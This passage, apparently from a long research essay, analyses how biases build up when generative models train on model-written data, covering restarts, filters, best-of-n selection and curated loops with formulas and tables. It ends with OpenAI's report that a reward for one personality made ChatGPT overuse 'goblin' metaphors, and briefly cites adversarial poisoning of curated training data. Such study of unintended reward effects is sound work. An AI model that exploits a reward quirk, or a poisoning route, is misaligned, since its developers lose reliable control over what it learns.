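which is 36% of the true value. With equal numbers of real and generated points, it would settle at 83%.

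In these simulations, adding generated data always seemed to improve the final estimate when sampling was unbiased. When sampling was biased, adding too much generated data made the estimate worse than one from the fresh real data alone. A stronger bias lowered the amount a developer could add before this happened, and collecting more real data did not keep raising it. Extra generated data can reduce sampling error but not bias, so a developer who already has plenty of real data has little to gain from it.

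Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about fixed data in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. They reused the same real images in every round, added generated images in a fixed ratio and continued training from the latest model. They proved that the chain is stable if the first model is good enough and each round uses fewer than about one generated image for every two real ones. Small errors in the first model then fade, and the total error stays within a roughly fixed multiple of the error from one round.

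That bound concerns the size of each round's training error, whatever its direction, so it also covers a bias that training introduces, but not biased sampling. With one generated image for every four real ones and a nearly perfect first model, the multiple is about 1.5, compared with 1/0.8, or 1.25, under the simple rule.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. In experiments with small pictures of objects, one model remained stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. With faces, it was stable only when there were fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

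The two groups disagree about whether fixed real data can be enough, partly because their experiments were designed differently. Bertrand and colleagues kept the share of real data constant, whereas in the face experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues that share fell as the pool of generated data grew. In the formulas above, the restoring rate depends on the share of human text, and reused human text pulls a common trait back as well as new human text does. New human text helps more with rare words and facts that the original sample missed.

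A web crawl is less controlled than any of these designs, because the developer cannot reliably tell human text from model text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a pool that keeps all earlier data and adds an unlabelled mixture of human and model data in each round. For a bell curve, the paper proves that any fixed share of human data in the mixture, however small, eventually brings the estimate back to the truth. The share can also shrink, if it does so slowly enough. Their criterion implies that if every round adds the same amount of data, a human share that falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, would be too small.

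Convergence can take a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer found that it slows once models generate more than half of each batch. In the simple arithmetic used here, an existing deviation in such a pool shrinks in proportion to t^(−λ). With 10% human text, the generation number has to increase about a thousandfold for the deviation to halve. Turgeman and Tirer's model also has no recurrent bias in the average. If it had one, the chain would approach b/λ instead of the truth, as in the last row of the table.

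The evidence from language models is thin. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) followed the open model Pythia-6.9B through three rounds of training with 30% synthetic data. The model's score on mathematical problems fell more between the first and second rounds than between the second and third. This slowdown fits the rule, which predicts that with 70% outside data each increase in the deviation will be 30% of the one before, but three rounds are too few to establish a plateau. In the GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues, 10% human text eliminated the rise in political slant, whereas the rule predicts that a constant push would still have built up to 6.5b in ten generations.

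### What a restart removes and what it brings back

Human text can only correct what a model learns from the current training set. If training continues from the latest model, its parameters also contain the old habits. Suppose a round of training moves the model only halfway towards its new training text. If 10% of that text is human, the round removes 5% of the deviation instead of 10%, and for the same b the plateau doubles from 10b to 20b.

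Restarting from the base model discards these accumulated changes, as in the restarted preference training by Roe and colleagues, where the growth almost disappeared.

But every restart also pulls the chain towards the base model's own deviation, B. If each new model ends up a share w of the way from its training text back to the base, and a share λ of that text is human, the deviation settles at

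B × w / (w + λ − wλ).

If w is 10%, then 10% human text lowers the final level from B to 53% of B, and 50% human text lowers it to 18%.

A restart also leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged, including generation settings such as Liu and Han's penalties on repeated words. If the network's architecture caused the cross-hatching in the generated faces, even a model trained from scratch with the same architecture would reproduce that bias.

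In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the gender gap rose in the first round with or without restarting from the base model. The experiment ran for five rounds, which is too few to show whether restarting lowered the final level.

### When human text has picked up model habits

All these formulas assume that human text does not change. In the biological comparison, fresh human text corresponds to immigration, which holds back a local change only if the newcomers have not changed in the same way.

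Suppose new human text has taken on a share g of the models' deviation. It then removes only λ(1 − g) of the deviation per generation, and the plateau rises to

b / [λ(1 − g)].

When 10% of the training data is human text that has picked up half of the deviation, the deviation levels off at 20b instead of 10b. If human writers adopted the whole deviation, their text would no longer reduce it, and it would grow by b every generation.

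Roughly the same formula applies when recent models wrote some of the text that a developer treats as human. If half of a training set is supposedly human but models wrote a quarter of that half, the real human share is 37.5% and the plateau is 2.7b instead of 2b. Visokay and colleagues estimated that close to a quarter of a recent web crawl was AI-generated.

Some traits of web text have already changed. Bestvater and colleagues found, for example, that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has become more common. A developer who used recent pages as a human reference would pull a model towards the new rate. These counts do not show whether people now use the construction more in their own writing, because the pages include model-written text. Testing that would require comparing writing that people produced without a model's help, such as supervised exam essays, from before and after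 2022.

A shift in human writing can also hide the build-up. If models have moved 5 points from the original human level and people have moved 4 in the same direction, comparing the models with current human text shows a deviation of only 1 point. Text from before ChatGPT's release avoids most of this problem and can be reused in every generation, but it doesn't cover later events or genuine changes in the language.

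### Testing the formulas with a known push

The value of b is unknown in the experiments so far, so they cannot test the formulas precisely. An experimenter could instead set the bias by using a program to edit each model's output, raising the share of "toward" over "towards" by exactly 1 percentage point before the next model trains on it. A parallel chain without the edits would show how much the models change the spelling on their own. If both spellings start at 50%, the formulas predict that the edits will raise the share of "toward" by the following numbers of percentage points.

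| Training set | After 10 generations | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model's text only | 10 | 30 |
| 10% human text | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 50% human text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All past data | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The longer run matters because a bias that keeps accumulating and one that levels off can look much alike after ten generations, and even more so after the five that Liu and Han ran with human text. Repeating each chain with and without restarts from the base model would show how much of the bias passes between generations through the parameters. In a further set of chains, the experimenter could edit the human text so that it shifts half as far as the models' output does, which should double the level at which the bias plateaus.

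Such a test would check the arithmetic but would not measure b in commercial models. Measuring b would require developers to publish how often selected traits occur in the training text and outputs of each of several successive models.

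## What changes when the training data are selected

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They discard text that fails a test, keep the best of several answers, or reward one style over another. In evolution, the influence of a mutation bias depends on whether selection acts on new variants one at a time or several at once. The same distinction applies to filters on training data.

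### The same preference applied in two ways

Suppose a model answers a question in style P 80% of the time and in style Q the other 20%, but the developer prefers Q.

A filter can apply this preference by checking each answer separately and accepting every Q but only half of the Ps. Out of 80 Ps and 20 Qs, 40 Ps and 20 Qs pass, so Ps still outnumber Qs by 2 to 1 in the next training set.

Alternatively, the model could write eight answers to each question, and a grader could keep the best one. If the grader always prefers Q, it keeps a P only when all eight answers are Ps, which happens 17% of the time (0.8⁸). It keeps a Q the other 83% of the time.

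Filtering each output separately is like choosing from the sushi conveyor, and the B/K formula applies. If the model writes P four times as often as Q and the filter favours Q by a factor of two, P ends up twice as common as Q (4/2). Choosing the best of eight outputs is like choosing from the buffet, where the proportions of P and Q hardly matter as long as there is at least one Q.

If Q is rare, however, most groups of eight contain no Q, so the grader cannot select for or against it in those groups. The table shows Q's share of the selected answers.

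| Q's share of the model's answers | Separate filter | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

In the bottom row, doubling how often the model writes Q would roughly double Q's share under all three methods. In the top row, doubling it from 20% to 40% would raise the best-of-eight result only from 83% to 98%. The model's tendencies therefore matter most when the preferred answer is rare. In the simulations of mutation supply described by Cano and colleagues, mutation bias likewise lost influence as mutations became more frequent.

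The two methods differ less over several generations. Suppose each new model learns the selected proportions exactly and adds no bias. The separate filter then halves the odds of P each time, from 4 to 2, 1 and 1/2, so Q becomes more common than P in the third generation. In the Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model, competition ends when one variant takes over the population, but in a training set the less common style usually survives, so the filter can act on it again.

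### Which regime training is in

An introduction bias has its full effect only when the competing variants are absent at the start and appear rarely. Common traits of text don't meet this condition. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky found that mutation bias no longer had an effect when the variants started at a share of 0.5%. In a batch of 50,000 passages, a style with that share appears in about 250. Alternatives in tone, wording or political slant are nearly always present in large numbers, so the closer comparison is with the classic calculation by Fisher and Haldane, in which mutation and selection act on existing variants.

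Their conclusion that selection must outweigh mutation does not carry over to model training, because it relied on mutation rates being tiny compared with selection coefficients. A training loop can change a common trait quickly. In Liu and Han's main experiment, the rate of function words fell by 27% in one generation. A filter that favours one form by a few per cent could easily be too weak to stop such a change.

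The rare-mutation condition may hold when a model searches for solutions to hard problems. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and trains it to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model finds a clumsy solution to a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts and an elegant one once in 40,000. In 1,000 attempts, it has about a 12% chance of finding at least one solution, but only about a 0.2% chance of finding both kinds. The first solution it finds will be clumsy four times out of five. Doubling the reward for elegance would make little difference, because the developer would rarely have both kinds to compare.

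Training on the clumsy solution would then make the model more likely to use it again, perhaps before the elegant one had ever appeared. The model's habits could matter even more here than the B/K formula implies. The formula divides by K because the fitter mutation is more likely to survive while it is rare. A developer who saves every success loses none by chance, so the odds stay at B.

This depends on the number of attempts. A million attempts would produce about 100 clumsy solutions and 25 elegant ones, and training could then reinforce whichever kind earned more reward. A model that has learned the clumsy method may still try others, so the first success is less final than fixation in a population. None of the experiments described so far recorded whether the order of discovery determined what a model learned.

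### When bias and selection both act in every generation

For common traits, the long-run outcome depends on which of the two forces is stronger. Let m be the factor by which the model's bias multiplies the odds of P in each generation, and k the factor by which selection multiplies the odds of Q. If the odds of P start at 1, then after t generations they are

(m/k)^t.

With m = 1.05 and k = 1.1, the odds shrink to 0.39 in 20 generations. The table compares this case with a filter that does not distinguish P from Q, and with one that favours P by the same factor of 1.1.

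| Filter | Change in the odds of P per generation | Odds of P after 20 generations | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the bias | × 1.05 | 2.65 | 73% |
| Opposed to the bias | × 0.95 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Aligned with the bias | × 1.16 | 18 | 95% |

Even a lenient filter can stop a bias of this size. Discarding one in every 21 texts that contain P gives k = 1.05, which cancels m exactly. But any difference between m and k compounds over generations, so a filter slightly weaker than the bias only slows the buildup.

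The calculation assumes that the bias works by reweighting. If the model instead converts 1% of the Qs into Ps each generation, a filter with k = 1.1 cannot remove P, because the model keeps reintroducing it. P's share of the selected text settles at about 10%, close to the u/s level from population genetics.

With sharpening, the outcome depends on how common P is at the start. At a temperature of 0.9, if P starts above 70%, sharpening outweighs a filter with k = 1.1 and P takes over. If P starts below 70%, the filter keeps it from taking over. A developer who applied the same filter to two chains with different starting shares of P could get opposite results.

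A filter can accidentally favour the same outputs as a model's bias, especially when the model grades its own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six language models that evaluated and revised their own answers. The models tended to favour their own output, and repeated revision increased this tendency even as the text became more fluent. Accurate outside feedback reduced it. The researchers did not retrain the models, but a developer who used such grades to choose training data would select for habits the model already had.

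Human graders may also favour some habits associated with language models. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that model architecture, sampling or the original training data caused the overuse of words such as "delve". Their results were consistent with training on human preferences playing a role, but they left the cause open. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that the same training explains why models overuse phrases that correct or strengthen what they have just said, such as "good, indeed excellent". It did not test this directly by comparing models before and after preference training.

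### What repeated selection leads to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out how a chain of models ends up if people select the outputs in every generation. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that shows four pictures for each request. The user can pick one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged pictures.

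In their model, every output x has a reward r(x), and the chance that a user picks it is proportional to e^r(x). If the user chooses among a very large number of candidates and the next model learns the selected outputs exactly, the probability of each output becomes

p(next) = p(now) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs).

The denominator is the same for every output, so each generation of selection multiplies the odds of Q against P by the selection factor k = e^(r(Q) − r(P)).

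The same preference has less effect when the user chooses among fewer candidates. If P and Q are equally common and k would be 1.1 with many candidates, a user who sees only two raises the odds of Q by a factor of about 1.05, which is barely enough to cancel the bias in the earlier example. However strong the preference, choosing among eight candidates can't make an output more than eight times as common in one generation.

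Ferbach and colleagues proved that the chain eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep their relative proportions from the first model. If users like two styles equally and the first model writes one of them four times as often, the final model will too. Similarly, the resistance mutations in the rifampicin experiment were about equally good, and their frequencies depended mainly on mutation rates.

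The proof assumes that each model copies the selected data faithfully. If each model instead had the same bias of 1.05 towards one of two equally rewarded styles, nothing would oppose it, and that style would take over. Selection can therefore counter a bias only in traits that affect the reward.

Selection also slows as it reduces variety. In each generation, the average of e^r rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. Once all the outputs earn the same reward, selection has no further effect. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection similarly ties the rate at which fitness rises to the genetic variation in fitness.

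Ferbach and colleagues also found an exact link to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. As the number of candidates grows without limit, t generations of selection give the same result as one such training run with a penalty of strength 1/t. Ten generations of mild selection are therefore equivalent to one run with a tenth of the penalty that matches a single generation.

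Researchers tested the theory on an image model trained on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a selection step kept 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class proportions became increasingly unequal even though the reward didn't specify a class. A developer who filters only for apparent quality could introduce a directional change in the same way.

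Adding real data limited the effect. With two real pictures for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly equal in size while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The paper proves a limit on how far the chain can move from the real data, but the proof requires more real data when users choose from more candidates. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, it requires more than three real examples for every selected one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that real data also pulled the classes back towards their original proportions when an adversary chose some of the training pictures, but that a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

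### When two groups select

Model-written text is often selected more than once, because a company chooses its training data and users choose what to post online. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop with two selectors. The Owner selects data and trains a model on them. The Public then selects from the model's outputs, and its choices join the dataset for the next round.

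The result depends on how far the Owner's and the Public's preferences overlap. If they have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If they share only some favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the chain ends with those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best.

The Owner's advantage comes partly from the model's assumption that the next generation's outputs match the Owner's selection exactly, while the Public's choices only add to the dataset. If both selections fully shaped the next model, their factors would multiply and the order would not matter. An Owner who favoured P by a factor of 1.05 would then lose to a Public that favoured Q by 1.1.

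The paper also proves that, when the two sides have different favourites, a loop of this kind cannot preserve what each side alone likes, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point all at once.

In a test with GPT-2, the two selectors chose sentences by length. Each round, the Owner chose 1,000 sentences for training, the model wrote 2,000, and the Public kept 1,000 of those. When both preferred four-word sentences, the average length reached four words within ten rounds. When their preferences did not overlap, the average settled at around four words, which the paper presents as a win for the Owner. But the paper gives two versions of the Owner's preferred range in this test, three to four words and one to three. The result fits the theory if the first is correct, but if the second is correct, the average ended outside the Owner's range.

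A later paper by the same team, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to avoid collapse. It analyses a loop that picks one of two reward functions at random for each choice. Suppose one reward always selects P, the other always selects Q, and the developer uses the P reward for 30% of the choices. The next training set will then be 30% P, whatever share the model started with. If P becomes rare, the P reward still decides 30% of the choices, so P recovers. In biology, selection can similarly preserve variety by favouring whichever variant is rare.

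In practice, each reward may also boost the outputs the other favours. If that boost is at most a tenth of the one it gives its own favoured outputs, an even mix of the two rewards would leave each group with between 44% and 56% of the total. The result also requires that both groups are present at the start and that selection consistently disfavours all other outputs.

This kind of selection would counter a model's recurrent bias towards P or Q, because each round of selection restores the balance between them. It would not correct a bias in something that neither reward measures, such as whether the model writes "toward" or "towards".

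### Filters with and without a standard

Riis distinguishes two ways text can enter a shared corpus. In descriptive publication, models publish what they generate without checking it against any standard, even if they plan ahead. In normative publication, they score or test the text, for example by running code or checking a proof.

To compare them, Riis asks how much of a text's structure a model with a short memory can reproduce. In the repeating sequence 00110011, each symbol is followed by 0 half the time and by 1 half the time, so a model that sees only the previous symbol learns that both are equally likely to come next. Its own output will look like coin flips. A model that sees the previous two symbols can continue the sequence perfectly.

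Riis's second theorem shows that under descriptive publication, a corpus can be stable only if the short-memory model can reproduce all its statistics. Looking further ahead then brings no benefit. Under normative publication, the corpus can become stable and keep longer patterns, provided the standard requires structure the short-memory model cannot produce. The proof covers only rules that favour better text gradually, because with a strict cut-off, a tiny change can make the outcome jump.

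Riis compared the descriptive and normative chains in a simulated language of five symbols. The short-memory model predicted each symbol from the previous two. Both chains started from the same corpus and ran for 40 generations. The gap between the corpus and the short-memory model's version of it fell almost to zero in the descriptive chain, but settled at 2.57 bits per five-symbol block, out of a possible 4.64, in the normative chain.

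The normative chain had an unusually strong form of selection. In every generation, 80% of the new text came directly from a fixed target distribution with long patterns. This is closer to a steady supply of outside text than to a filter that selects good examples from a model's outputs. The simulation shows that a standard can preserve structure, but not how well an ordinary quality filter would preserve it.

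A filter can also preserve the wrong things. When Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with a filter that favoured words the model could easily continue from, the model kept using its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Riis also notes that keeping only finished work can remove the failed attempts from which a later model might learn to debug code or search for a proof.

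Guo and colleagues tested filters on real language models. In each of ten generations, they trained the models on all the generated passages, a random 70% of them, or the best 70% according to a larger model. The larger model scored passages on whether it could answer questions about them, whether they were consistent and how well they could be summarised. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B at generation 10, with the regularity of English and German verbs and Turkish word forms.

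| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Regularity, English | 0.62 | 0.87 | – | 0.71 |
| Regularity, German | 0.48 | 0.70 | – | 0.55 |
| Regularity, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.91 | – | 0.79 |

As expected, the random filter made no significant difference to compositionality. The quality filter kept compositionality above its starting level, although it peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and then began to fall. The evaluator came from the same family as the model that wrote the text, so it might have been biased toward familiar writing, but an evaluator from another family produced the same effect.

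The results for regularity give a rough estimate of m and k. Without a filter, the odds of regular English verb forms rose from 1.6 to 6.7 in ten generations, so m was about 1.15 per generation. With the quality filter, the odds rose to 2.4, an average factor of 1.04 per generation. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, k was about 1.11, which is large but smaller than m. The filter removed about two-thirds of the increase in regularity.

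Without a filter, however, the odds grew by 9% in the first generation and by about 19% per generation in the last three. Because the factor changed, the bias was not simple reweighting. The filter did not target verb forms. It might have counteracted regularisation because passages with forms such as "wringed" scored worse, but the experiment did not test this. A general quality filter can counteract one bias, leave another unchanged and strengthen a third, so developers would need to measure its effect on each trait separately.

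### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors because a reward favoured such metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

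ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for a playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used one reward to encourage the Nerdy personality. It compared outputs for the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI had unintentionally selected for creature metaphors. It did not publish the size of the advantage, so k is unknown.

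The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them as with them. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the style over from one setting to the other. This could happen within a single training run, without any model learning from an earlier model's text.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that does involve recursive training. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words. The model then used those words more often, and some of its outputs became examples for fine-tuning, which made it still more likely to use them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

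OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for Codex, its coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

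The rise in GPT-5.5 would be expected if recycled text strengthened the habit, but OpenAI did not measure how much of it came from recycled data. The reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, and the habit could have spread from Nerdy training as it had before. The episode is therefore strong evidence that selection can set the direction of a change, but weaker evidence that recursive training made the change larger.

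The reward acted as a selection factor in favour of creature words. Those words already appeared in some of the model's outputs, so the reward could make them more common without a rare new variant having to appear first. The model's own habits may still have influenced which creatures spread. If the reward favoured goblins and dragons equally, whichever creature the model already mentioned more often would have gained more mentions. OpenAI does not report whether this happened.

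A direct test of the feedback loop would remove the creature-friendly reward from two copies of a model, then train one on the unedited recycled answers and the other on the same answers with mentions of creatures removed. Any difference in their use of "goblin" would come from the recycled words.

Researchers have already built a dataset that could form part of such a test. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes giving Qwen3-4B the opening of the Nerdy instructions, telling it to mention a goblin in every answer, running it on 10,000 prompts, and keeping only the answers that mentioned one. Training a model on these answers would introduce the habit without any reward. An experimenter could then run the loop for several generations, with and without a grader that scores goblin answers slightly higher, and measure how much of the growth comes from the grader and how much from repeated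 training alone.
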